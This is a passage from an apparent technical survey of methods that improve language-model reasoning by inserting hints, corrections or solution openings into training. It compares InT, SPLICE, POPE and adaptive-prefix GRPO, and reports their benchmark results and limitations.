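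The comparison with rewritten traces is more useful for judging the hint, because in both cases the model wrote the text itself and could see the reference solution. Rewriting the whole trace raised the reward on the training problems to 23.2%, well above reinforcement learning alone, but gave a lower average on the benchmarks. Rewriting a single step improved both. This is consistent with the damage described in the previous section from traces written after the model was shown the answer, although here the model saw full solutions.

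A 2025 workshop version, *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, had an outside oracle write the corrections. Its abstract reports that the method "solves 16% more hard test problems", but gives no baseline except that the problems were previously unsolved. The closest detailed results are in the appendix on e3-1.7B with Gemini's corrections. On hard test problems, pass@8 was 23.6% with InT, 15.9% with reinforcement learning alone and 14.8% after fine-tuning on full solutions. Neither gap matches the 16% figure, in percentage points or in relative terms. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the training set, because both baselines did their reinforcement learning on 1,216 mostly easier problems, while InT used only 64 hard ones.

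### Is finding the error easier than solving the problem?

InT assumes that a model can compare its attempt with a reference solution even when it couldn't have found that solution itself. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested older models on wrong solutions in which annotators had marked the first error. Llama-3.1-405B, which solves 96.8% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, found the first error in 49.9% of wrong solutions to such problems. With the reference solution, that rose to 62.4%. On harder problems, the reference solution raised its accuracy from 24.1% to 39.5%. Random guessing would have scored 18.3% on the grade-school problems and 9.5% on the harder ones.

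For problems a model can already solve, then, finding someone else's error is harder than solving the problem. But InT is meant for problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, and finding the error even 40% of the time would be far easier than that. The assumption that finding the error is easier than solving the problem is therefore plausible for these problems, but the model probably places many of the errors at the wrong step. Yang and colleagues judge corrections by whether continuations succeed, and don't report how often the model chose the right step.

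A reference solution often takes a different route from the student's attempt, so their steps don't line up. When Srivatsa and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-405B adapt the reference to the student's method, its accuracy on the harder problems rose again, to 47.9%. This didn't work for Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialized in mathematics. It often left the first error in place and added contradictory steps later to force the known answer, much as models do when given the answer in STaR.

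Newer models still often fail to locate the first wrong step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Giving the models the correct final answer, but not a worked solution, raised the share of first errors they located exactly from 26% to 38%. They missed fewer errors, but the share they placed too late rose from 21% to 35%. The right location is also partly a matter of judgment. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators chose exactly the same step only 43% of the time. For similar reasons, *MInTRL* (2026), which inserts corrections early in reinforcement learning, works with whole steps rather than trying to find the first wrong token.

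An incorrect reference solution is worse than none. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a wrong answer as certainly correct, models reported errors in sound solutions 58 percentage points more often, usually placing the error in a middle step. This matters for InT because Gemini wrote some of its reference solutions. If one had a wrong answer, InT's filter would keep exactly the "corrections" that led the model to that answer.

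### When the correction is in the wrong place

If the model picks a step before the true error, the steps kept in the text are correct, and it only has to redo some good work. Picking a step after the error is worse. In the example, picking the fifth step would leave "50 + 20 + 10 = 80" in the text that InT trains on, so fine-tuning would make the mistake more probable. The filter gives only partial protection, since one of the 32 continuations might correct the mistake or reach 40 by luck.

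Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured how much locating the first error too late reduces success when there is no replacement step. They had eight models find the first error in their own failed traces and restart from just before it. Restarts succeeded 2.7 times as often when a panel of three Claude models judged that the steps kept contained no error. Some of this difference may arise because errors in easier problems are easier both to find and to fix.

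*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), by the same group, trains models this way. Its method, SRPO, samples several continuations from before the suspected error and applies reinforcement learning only to those continuations. The only reference it needs is the final answer. On programming problems, about half of the restarts came too late. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the restart was early enough and in 16.3% when it wasn't. SRPO generally beat GRPO, while restarting at random points did about as well as GRPO, so locating the error can help even without a hint. But after training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% on olympiad problems like those it had trained on, down from 26.0%. Its gains were mostly in other subjects, so the results are only weak evidence that it learned to solve harder mathematics.

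### Hints placed by hand

People can also choose where to intervene. For *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), annotators inserted hints into traces for 30 competition problems, and the model continued from there. The team had first tried using DeepSeek models to place the hints but found their placement too imprecise.

These hints address wasted effort rather than wrong steps. The model got a hint to use Python when it began a long calculation by hand, and a hint not to bother when it started to recheck Python's arithmetic. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the 30 traces shortened its answers by about 30%, but average accuracy on five benchmarks barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.8%. Accuracy rose to 81.3% after the team sampled more solutions from this model, removed the wrong and inefficient ones, and retrained on 830 examples. A model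 trained on 800 traces that simply opened with a suggestion to use Python scored 81.8%. Careful placement of the hints therefore made the model's answers shorter but wasn't needed for the higher accuracy.

### When the whole approach is wrong

Correcting one step assumes that the steps before it are worth keeping. A trace can contain only true statements and still be heading nowhere, for example by checking cases one at a time when there are infinitely many. InT's prompt tells the model to leave the replacement empty if it finds no critical error, so such a trace produces no training example. (SPLICE, the subject of the next section, inserts hints into traces that have stalled.)

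A misread question causes a different problem, because the reasoning that follows may be consistent with the misreading. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models located these errors much later than they occurred, but showed no such tendency for calculation mistakes. If a model locates a misreading too late, InT would keep and train on a long stretch of reasoning about the wrong question.

A replacement can change the approach, as in the example about sequences, where the new step was to consider sequences with only finitely many values. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explicitly includes such changes in its method. If most of a model's attempts at a problem end in the same wrong answer, the method treats the failure as a conceptual flaw instead of a slip. A teacher model then writes several corrections, using techniques such as an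 alternative method or working backward, while keeping as much of the correct reasoning as possible. If the model misread the question, there might be no correct reasoning to keep, and the teacher would then write the complete solution.

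## Hints of rising strength inserted into a stalled trace: SPLICE

InT keeps a correction only if a continuation from it reaches the right final answer. Proof problems have no final answer to check, because the solution is the argument itself. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer check with a strong model that can read a reference solution. In the paper's method, SPLICE, this model judges each attempt, cuts it back and inserts a hint, which becomes stronger each time the attempt fails to advance.

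SPLICE uses three models:

- The demonstrator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes the reasoning traces.
- The tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro with two cheaper Gemini models for lighter jobs, checks the demonstrator's work against the reference solution and writes the hints.
- The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trains on the finished traces.

SPLICE therefore repairs the demonstrator's failures rather than the student's. The student is not involved until the traces are complete, so the mistakes that the hints address may differ from the ones it would make. InT and POPE, the subject of the next section, instead give hints to the model they are training.

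### Check, cut back, hint, resume

The tutor first divides the reference solution into an ordered list of substeps. The loop then works as follows:

1. The demonstrator writes a reasoning trace and a final solution.
2. The tutor judges the solution five times, without seeing the trace. If all five verdicts are favorable, the trace enters the dataset.
3. Otherwise, the tutor marks each substep as correct, incorrect or missing in the solution. It also picks the last paragraph of the trace that did useful work, such as deriving a correct substep, setting a relevant subgoal or trying a new angle.
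4. If more substeps are correct than in any earlier round, the hint level falls by one. If not, the attempt has stalled and the level rises by one.
5. A program deletes everything after the chosen paragraph and adds a hint about the first substep that isn't yet correct. The demonstrator resumes from there.

The loop stops after at most 15 stretches of generation, each up to 16,000 tokens long. The tutor intervenes only when it has a complete solution to judge, so a stall means that a whole attempt added no new substep.

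Unlike InT, SPLICE keeps everything up to the latest useful paragraph, so an earlier mistake or dead end can remain in the trace. Mahdavi and colleagues say the cut falls at the last verified step, but under the tutor's instructions, a paragraph counts as useful even if its result isn't correct yet. The tutor also accepts a trace based only on the final solution, so the reasoning that the student trains on may still contain errors.

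### The five hint levels

Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The reference solution factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), shows that this product is divisible by 2 and by 3, and concludes that it is divisible by 6. The demonstrator has factored the expression and proved divisibility by 2, but has asserted divisibility by 3 without proving it.

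| Level | What the hint reveals | Hint in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Show that the product is divisible by 3. |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | Show that one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3. |
| 2 | A method for proving the claim | Take the three possible remainders of n on division by 3, and find the multiple of 3 in each case. |
| 3 | An outline of the whole missing argument | Remainder 0 makes n the multiple, remainder 1 makes it n − 1, and remainder 2 makes it n + 1. Combine this with divisibility by 2. |
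| 4 | The stuck step, carried out in full | If n = 3k, n is a multiple of 3. If n = 3k + 1, n − 1 = 3k. If n = 3k + 2, n + 1 = 3(k + 1). |

Levels 3 and 4 are almost the same on such a small problem. In an olympiad proof, the outline might take a few lines, while the stuck step might take a page. Level 4 stops after that step, and the demonstrator finishes the proof.

The first hint is at level 0 if the rejected solution got any substep right, and at level 1 otherwise. Reaching level 4 takes at least four stalls, so the demonstrator gets the full step only after weaker hints have failed. Liao and colleagues also grade their hints by strength, but they draw the level at random, and only when a problem gives no training signal.

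A supervisor who knew only part of the solution could give some of the weaker hints, but couldn't count the correct substeps to decide when to strengthen them.

### Getting a model to follow an inserted hint

In early runs, the demonstrator often ignored its hints. It either ended its reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively" and went back to its own approach.

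Other models do the same even when the inserted text solves the problem. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted the full correct solution into traces for AIME 2024 problems, worded as the model's own next thought. The models often kept reasoning at length, and sometimes rejected the solution and gave a wrong answer. One model tentatively accepted the correct value almost 3,000 tokens later, "given the time I have".

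In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave each of ten models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that the weaker model had solved at most once in eight tries. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% with the help. Li and Goyal attribute this to models learning to reason alone, which gives them no practice in building on another model's text.

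Inserted text can still have a strong effect. When Li and Goyal inserted the beginning of a solution to a different problem, AM-Thinking-32B recovered only 33.4% of the time on problems it normally always solved, even though it was the best of their 15 models on mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserted hints reliably changed models' answers across 45,000 samples. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), instructions placed in the reasoning raised refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40%. Adopting a suggested answer or obeying a simple instruction probably takes less skill than continuing someone else's proof.

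Mahdavi and colleagues took three measures to make the demonstrator use its hints:

- The tutor rewrites each hint in the demonstrator's style, without adding any mathematics, so that it reads like the demonstrator's own thought.
- Each hint opens by stating that the reasoning isn't finished, then names something to verify and asks two to five questions. At level 4, an instruction to check the derivation and use it replaces the questions.
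- For 200 tokens after the hint, the demonstrator cannot end its reasoning or use any of eleven words, including "wait", "but", "however", "maybe" and "no".

In the example, a hint might begin: "I'm not ready to conclude. Let me check n = 4, where the product is 3 · 4 · 5 = 60. Why must such a product always be divisible by 3?"

The SPLICE paper reports that these measures made the demonstrator take up hints more often, but it doesn't give the rates with and without them. Banning those words also makes it harder for the demonstrator to reject a bad hint from the tutor, because a model uses the same words to object to a mistake.

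### How many failures the hints repaired

The 2,500 training problems came from the AIME and from olympiads, most of which ask for proofs. The demonstrator solved 768 without help. With hints, it solved another 1,362, or 79% of the rest, for a total of 2,130 accepted traces. It never completed the other 370.

These numbers don't show how many of the 1,362 problems needed a hint. The demonstrator had only one unaided attempt at each problem, although Mahdavi and colleagues say that the 768 traces cover "every problem the demonstrator solves unaided". The hinted runs had up to 15 stretches of generation, and the tutor checked every completed solution. More unaided attempts would probably have solved some of the problems that were solved with hints. Cutting the trace back and resuming without a hint might also have solved some of them, as this helped in one of the two InT experiments that tested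 it.

### Results against unaided traces

Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned the student separately on five sets of traces. One baseline set contained all 2,500 unaided traces, and the other contained only the 768 correct ones. The remaining three sets contained SPLICE traces with different amounts of filtering. The researchers tested each model with eight attempts at each of 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and 32 attempts at each of 45 proof problems. Three judge models graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and their combined grades had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 other proofs.

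| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 | Proof attempts that ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, all | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 | 1,268 |
| Unaided, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 | 827 |
| SPLICE, unfiltered | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 | 843 |
| SPLICE, defective traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 | 820 |
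| SPLICE, excessive hints also removed | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 | 927 |

The main version of SPLICE excludes the defective traces. Compared with training on all unaided traces, it raised AIME accuracy by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the mean proof score by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27). The proof score rose on 33 of the 45 problems and fell on 12.

The correct unaided traces are the better baseline for judging the hints, because they passed the same checks. Against this baseline, SPLICE gained 4.6 points on AIME, with an interval that excludes zero. On proofs, which the method was designed for, it gained 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23), while the unfiltered version gained 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27). These intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for chance differences between training runs, and the recipe lists a single random seed.

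SPLICE also had more than 2.5 times as many traces as this baseline, and they covered harder problems. No run collected more correct traces by plain resampling, so the gain could come from the hints or from the additional solved problems. The baseline student also had an unusual fault. In 76% of its proof attempts, it ended its reasoning with a marker meant for calling a tool.

The proof scores are low throughout. About two thirds of the SPLICE student's attempts scored below 1. The number of attempts scoring at least 6 rose from 20 to 41, but the number of problems with such an attempt rose only from five to six, so the gain came mostly from succeeding more often on a few problems.

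The student also got worse at stopping. After training on SPLICE traces, 43% of its proof attempts didn't stop by themselves, usually because the student had begun to repeat itself, compared with 12% after training on all unaided traces. Mahdavi and colleagues cut off the repetition, closed the reasoning and let the student write up its solution. They did this for every student and supplied no mathematics, so the comparison is fair, but 24 of the SPLICE student's 41 best proofs needed this intervention. If attempts that didn't stop by themselves had scored zero, the mean score would have been about 0.64 for SPLICE and 0.87 for all unaided traces.

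### What the student learned to write

The student trains on the whole trace, including the hints, with only the problem in its prompt, so it learns to write the hints itself. In the test, it wrote passages resembling the tutor's hints in 30.5% of proof attempts and 22.2% of AIME attempts, while students trained without hints never wrote any.

To see what these passages do, Mahdavi and colleagues counted the tokens where the model's entropy was above 2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely next tokens. They scored the SPLICE student's test traces with the model from before fine-tuning and again with the model from after it.

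| Part of the trace | Uncertain tokens per 1,000, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-like passages | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Up to three paragraphs afterwards | 17.3 | 35.0 |
| Everything else | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Training made the student more confident overall but less certain after a hint-like passage. The wording of these passages became highly predictable, while the tutor's hints remained much less predictable. This suggests that the student had learned a stock phrase of its own rather than memorized the tutor's text. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret the phrase as marking a difficult point, after which the student explores more widely.

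Another possibility is that the student is reproducing a side effect of how the traces were made. After each hint, the demonstrator had to continue from unfamiliar text without using some of its most common words, which would make its writing less predictable. Traces with hints did contain many more uncertain tokens than unaided ones.

Either way, the passages don't seem to help much. Proof attempts that contained one averaged 1.48, and the others averaged 1.00. But the student wrote the passages mostly on problems of medium difficulty, where it scores better anyway. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the difference to 0.16 (0.01 to 0.34). The difference disappears among attempts that scored at least 4, though only eight problems had such attempts both with and without a passage.

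The deciding test would keep the hints in the traces but mask them from the loss, so that the student is conditioned on the hints but not trained to generate them. If the gain remained, it would have to come from the demonstrator's reasoning after the hints. Mahdavi and colleagues propose this test but haven't run it.

Results from other tasks differ on whether training on the inserted tokens helps. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with hints to train a model to evaluate translations. Including the hint tokens in the loss lowered the model's exact-match accuracy by 4.03 points. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese. Wherever a trace broke the instruction, an editor inserted a correction,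 on average less than two tokens long. Training on only the corrections raised compliance from 13% to 87%, while training on the same traces in full raised it to 40.3%.

Learning the inserted tokens was harmful when they were outside help, but useful when they were the desired behavior. SPLICE's hints could be either, since asking "what still needs proof?" is a good habit, but the student can't count on producing a ready-made derivation. The corrections of Yakovleva and colleagues didn't teach mathematics, and accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 61% to 57%.

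### Damage from too many hints

Mahdavi and colleagues filtered the accepted traces in two stages, using records made during generation. They first removed 121 defective traces, most of them damaged when the tutor shortened overlong traces. This raised AIME accuracy from 61.5% to 64.4% and the number of proofs scoring at least 6 from 25 to 41, but the mean proof score fell from 1.21 to 1.15.

The second stage removed 219 traces in which the demonstrator had reached the strongest hint level and still made no progress. Such traces can contain a series of unhelpful hints, and a student that imitates them may learn to repeat itself. After this filter, the number of proof attempts that ended by themselves rose from 820 to 927, which reversed only part of the drop from the 1,268 seen after training on all unaided traces. Fewer of the other attempts fell into repetition, while accuracy and mean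 score hardly changed.

Excessive hints may also narrow the student's range of methods, because the tutor measures progress by the substeps of one reference solution. After training on the unfiltered traces, the student tried 3.09 different approaches per proof problem, compared with 3.49 after training on the correct unaided traces and about 3.4 after training on either filtered set.

In *MedEvo*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of hints per trace and repaired the failures of the model they were training, Qwen3.5-9B. For each wrong answer to a medical question with images, GPT-5.6-sol located the first important error without seeing the correct answer and wrote a hint. Qwen3.5-9B continued from the hint and then trained on the repaired trace, hint included. It scored 65.57% before training, 66.78% after training with one hint per trace and 67.01% with three, but only 64.10%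 with eight, which was worse than before training.

A single short hint can also be enough. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) compared a model's failed attempts to fix software bugs with the correct fix, and put a hint of about one sentence at the start of the next attempt. After training on the successful hinted attempts, Qwen2.5-72B fixed 51.2% of a set of real bugs. It fixed 45.6% with a method that gave longer plans, and 44.0% after training only on its unaided successes.

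### How strong the tutor has to be

SPLICE's tutor was stronger than both the demonstrator and the student. Although it could see the reference solution, it still had to judge unfamiliar proofs, find the gap and, at level 4, write out the missing step, so some of the gain may come from the tutor's own ability. Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested how much weaker the tutor could be.

In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, a 20-billion-parameter model that could see the right answer wrote hints for an equally strong model. Using a hint writer about six times as large made no measurable difference. But generic hints worked as well as ones that gave the correct next step, so writing useful hints may not have required much skill. Many of the errors came from choosing the wrong financial convention, which is probably easier to spot than a gap in an olympiad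 proof when the writer can see the answer.

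## The opening of a solution as the hint in reinforcement learning: POPE

SPLICE repairs failed traces and fine-tunes a student on them, including the hints. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hints within reinforcement learning. Its method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration, puts the opening of a reference solution in the prompt, lets the model finish the solution and rewards it for a correct answer. The method is meant for problems so hard that nearly every group of rollouts without a hint is a zero-signal group.

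1. The trainer collects problems that the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, fails 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.
2. For each problem, the trainer tries openings of the reference solution at evenly spaced lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, it picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. The hinted prompt contains the problem, the opening and an instruction to study what the opening establishes and complete the solution.
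4. GRPO then trains the model on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted prompts, with eight rollouts for each.

POPE computes the loss for each rollout conditional on the prompt that produced it, with or without the hint. The reference text appears only in the prompt, so the model is never trained to predict it. But if the model restates the opening in its own words and then gets the right answer, the update reinforces the restatement too.

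An opening can also reveal the answer. One of the published examples asks for the size of the smallest set of distinct real numbers in which every number is the sum of k others. The answer is k + 4, and the reference solution states it less than a third of the way through, before giving any argument. Qu and colleagues don't describe a check for this.

### Remedies that don't need a solution

Qu and colleagues first tried three standard ways to make a model explore more, but none helped it solve noticeably more of the hard problems than ordinary GRPO did.

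An entropy bonus rewards the model for being less certain of its next token. The uncertainty soon grew out of control, and the model never recovered.

Looser clipping lets one update raise a token's probability further, which should help the model learn from a rare success, but it also made the output more random. Qu and colleagues explain that a correct trace on a hard problem contains many improbable tokens, often words such as "wait" that begin a change of direction. One update makes these words more likely but can't teach the model the rest of the trace, so the model gives its usual continuation less probability without learning the new one.

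The third remedy was to optimize pass@k directly, which rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds. This still gives no signal when every attempt fails, and the model solved fewer hard problems as k increased. Qu and colleagues blame the formula for rewarding wrong attempts too. With one right attempt in eight and k = 4, each wrong attempt receives 43% as much reward as the right one. But the absolute gap between the two rewards is larger than with k = 1 (0.29 versus 0.125), so this can't be the whole explanation.

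### Interference between easy and hard problems

Qu and colleagues also tested whether skills learned on easy problems might help with hard ones. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster at first, but leveled off below the result of training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate worked even less well.

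They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the learning signal from a problem with success rate p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and 0.001 for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Both problems update the same parameters, so the easy one largely determines how they change. As the model learns habits that work on easy problems, it may become less likely to try the approaches a hard problem needs.

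To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on just two problems, one easy and one hard. With the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until it happened to solve it, after which it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. The paper describes adding a closely related easy problem as a slight help in one place and as a hindrance in another. Adding the hinted version of the hard problem worked best.

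The hinted version and the two easy problems had similar success rates before training, so the hinted version's advantage came from being the same problem, not merely from being easy enough to provide a signal. This is good evidence that the hint's content matters, though it comes from a single hard problem.

### What the hints added to ordinary reinforcement learning

The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 in percent. The hard problems are the training problems themselves, without hints.

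| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Ordinary RL, hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Ordinary RL, with 256 easy problems | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| POPE, with 256 easy problems | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
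| Ordinary RL, with 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

Qu and colleagues report that POPE solves 10% more of the hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning does (42.5% against 32.9%). The untrained model solved 7.4%, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for nearly three quarters of the total improvement. The untrained model could therefore already solve some of these problems in fresh attempts, although its first 128 attempts had failed.

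Extra sampling probably doesn't explain POPE's lead. The appendix lists a single schedule of 1,000 training steps. If every run followed it, POPE made no more attempts per hard problem than ordinary training did, and half of its attempts included a hint. POPE did need additional sampling to find suitable openings.

POPE's headline contest results are 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16 on AIME 2025, after training with 256 easy problems. The untrained model scored 48% and 77%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 57.2% and 82.5%, so the hints added only 1.6 and 1.4 points. AIME has 30 problems, so each of these gains amounts to less than half a problem.

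The hints helped more on HMMT, the harder contest, where they raised pass@16 by 3.7, 4.3 and 10.3 points in the three comparisons. Qu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, but the differences all favor the hints.

With ordinary training, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Interference may not be the only cause, because the hard problems then made up only a fifth of the training set, so the model may have practiced them less. With POPE, however, the unhinted hard problems were an even smaller share of the training set, and pass@1 fell only from 15.5% to 14.0%.

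Fine-tuning on the same material worked much less well. Qu and colleagues trained the model on the same openings followed by successful continuations sampled from the model. Pass@1 on the hard problems was 5.1%, below ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning gave results barely better than ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on complete reference solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% and lowered AIME accuracy to 33.9%.

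### Why the skill might carry over

POPE rewards the model for finishing solutions that someone else started. It isn't obvious why this should help when the model has to start by itself.

Qu and colleagues suggest that training happens in two stages. The model first learns to finish a solution from the promising point where the hint leaves it. When it later works without the hint, it only has to reach such a point, because it already knows what to do next. This requires the hinted and unhinted attempts to overlap. Qu and colleagues argue that they overlap because the model follows the instruction to build on text it would never have written, and because it often goes back to check or redo earlier steps.

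In the earlier problem of proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6, the opening might factor the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1). A model that continues directly from the factors practices only the rest of the proof. If it first checks the factoring, by taking out n and then splitting n² − 1, it also practices deriving the factors from the original expression.

To test this account, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the opening. The model then solved more of the hinted problems but fewer of the unhinted ones. This result fits both their account and a simpler one, in which the model learns the opening's content by restating it and being rewarded for the whole text.

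They also compared attempts made without the hint at one problem, finding the largest possible value of a sum over numbers arranged in a cycle. The hint had introduced the sequence 1, x, x², … for a small x. After training with the usual instruction, the model considered making each number much larger than those after it, which is the idea behind the sequence, but didn't use the sequence. After training with the changed instruction, its attempt didn't resemble the hint.

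Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that training on hinted problems alone can improve performance on the unhinted versions, an effect they call back-generalization. Their method, PrefixRL, takes the openings from correct traces that the model itself produced after extensive sampling, so the hints contain no outside knowledge. Even counting the compute used for that sampling, PrefixRL reached a given accuracy on the training problems twice as fast as fine-tuning on the traces followed by reinforcement learning, and it ended with more than three times the accuracy. Hints may therefore help partly by saving the model from repeating a long search.

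The model didn't simply learn to imitate the openings. In controlled experiments, it sometimes abandoned a poor strategy even though the opening used it.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that what a model learns with hints may not transfer to prompts without them. Suppose a shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while a sound method works 40% of the time either way. Training only on hinted prompts favors the shortcut, which leaves the model unable to solve the problem unaided. POPE's equal mix of hinted and unhinted prompts wouldn't prevent this, because the shortcut would succeed on 50% of all prompts and the sound method on only 40%.

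Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for a mix of hinted and unhinted problems is also optimal for the unhinted ones. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that some policy the model can represent solves every problem without a hint. There is no such policy in the counterexample. (HiLL, the subject of the next section, uses a bound on how much hinted success carries over.)

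### How much of the solution to reveal

Setlur and colleagues measured success on five problems as they revealed more of a correct trace. Success stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, then jumped. A slightly longer opening can therefore raise success sharply or not at all on a given problem. The best length also changes during training, because a hint that the model needed at first may later make the problem too easy.

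*GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) had earlier lengthened the hint in stages. When all attempts at a problem fail, the method adds the first 25% of the solution to the prompt, and later in training 50% or 75% if needed. It computes the loss with the hint in the prompt. For example, a model might fail to work out how many whole-number lengths are possible for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 5 and 7. Half of a solution might establish that the length is more than 2 and less than 12, leaving the model to count the whole numbers from 3 to 11.

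With Qwen2.5-7B, GHPO averaged 44.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for ordinary GRPO. A version that introduced harder problems in a second stage of training, and always revealed half of each solution to them, scored 42.2%. The same two-stage training without hints scored 41.5%, so the fixed hints added only 0.7 points.

GHPO did worse than GRPO in tests by another group. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on problems with images, and the model averaged 51.8% with GHPO and 56.5% with GRPO. Their own method, which reveals more of the solution for harder problems, scored 58.6%. They also found that putting hinted and unhinted attempts in the same GRPO group made unhinted performance collapse, because the hinted attempts received most of the reward. POPE avoids this by putting the two kinds of attempts in separate groups.

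AdaPrefix-GRPO, by Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length continuously to keep the success rate near one half, where the learning signal is strongest. Every ten steps, it measures the success rate s over recent attempts and updates the revealed share ρ of the solution:

ρ_next = ρ + (0.5 − s) · (ρ − ρ_prev)/(s − s_prev)

Suppose revealing 50% of each solution gave a 60% success rate, and revealing 45% gave 55%. The next share to reveal is then 0.45 + (−0.05) · (−0.05)/(−0.05) = 0.40. Harder problems get up to 15 percentage points more, and easier ones up to 15 points less. During the last fifth of training, the maximum length of the opening shrinks to zero. AdaPrefix-GRPO keeps the opening in the context but excludes its tokens from the loss, so, like POPE, it trains hinted attempts under the hinted prompt.

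Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested it without hints on 1,000 similar ones. All runs used the same amount of computation, not counting AdaPrefix-GRPO's initial measurement of difficulty.

| How the revealed length is set | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No hints, ordinary GRPO | 30.1% |
| Fixed before training | 35.9% |
| Fixed, then reduced to zero at the end | 38.7% |
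| Adjusted during training, the same for all problems | 45.3% |
| Adjusted during training, with offsets for difficulty | 48.2% |

The fixed-length method is Beliaev's version of PrefixRL, which averaged 36.2% over three runs. It used the same reference solutions, so most of the gain came from adjusting the length during training. Aiming for a success rate of exactly 50% mattered less. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave accuracies between 46.5% and 48.2%, and a target of 12.5% gave 41.9%, still well above the fixed-length method.

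Starting partway through a solution also makes attempts shorter, so AdaPrefix-GRPO made about two passes through the training problems for every one by ordinary GRPO. The extra passes don't account for the gain, because the other methods stayed far behind even when they ran for the same number of steps and used more computation.

After training, the model solved about 17% of the problems it had failed 16 times in a row. Some of these may have been within its reach from the start, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time. Beliaev doesn't report what share of such problems ordinary GRPO solved. On the new problems, however, pass@16 rose from 32.8% to 56.3%, compared with 35.1% for GRPO, so the model didn't just become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

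The gains were smaller for larger models, falling from 22.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B to 9.2 for Qwen3-4B. Hints may therefore help stronger models less unless the problems also get harder.

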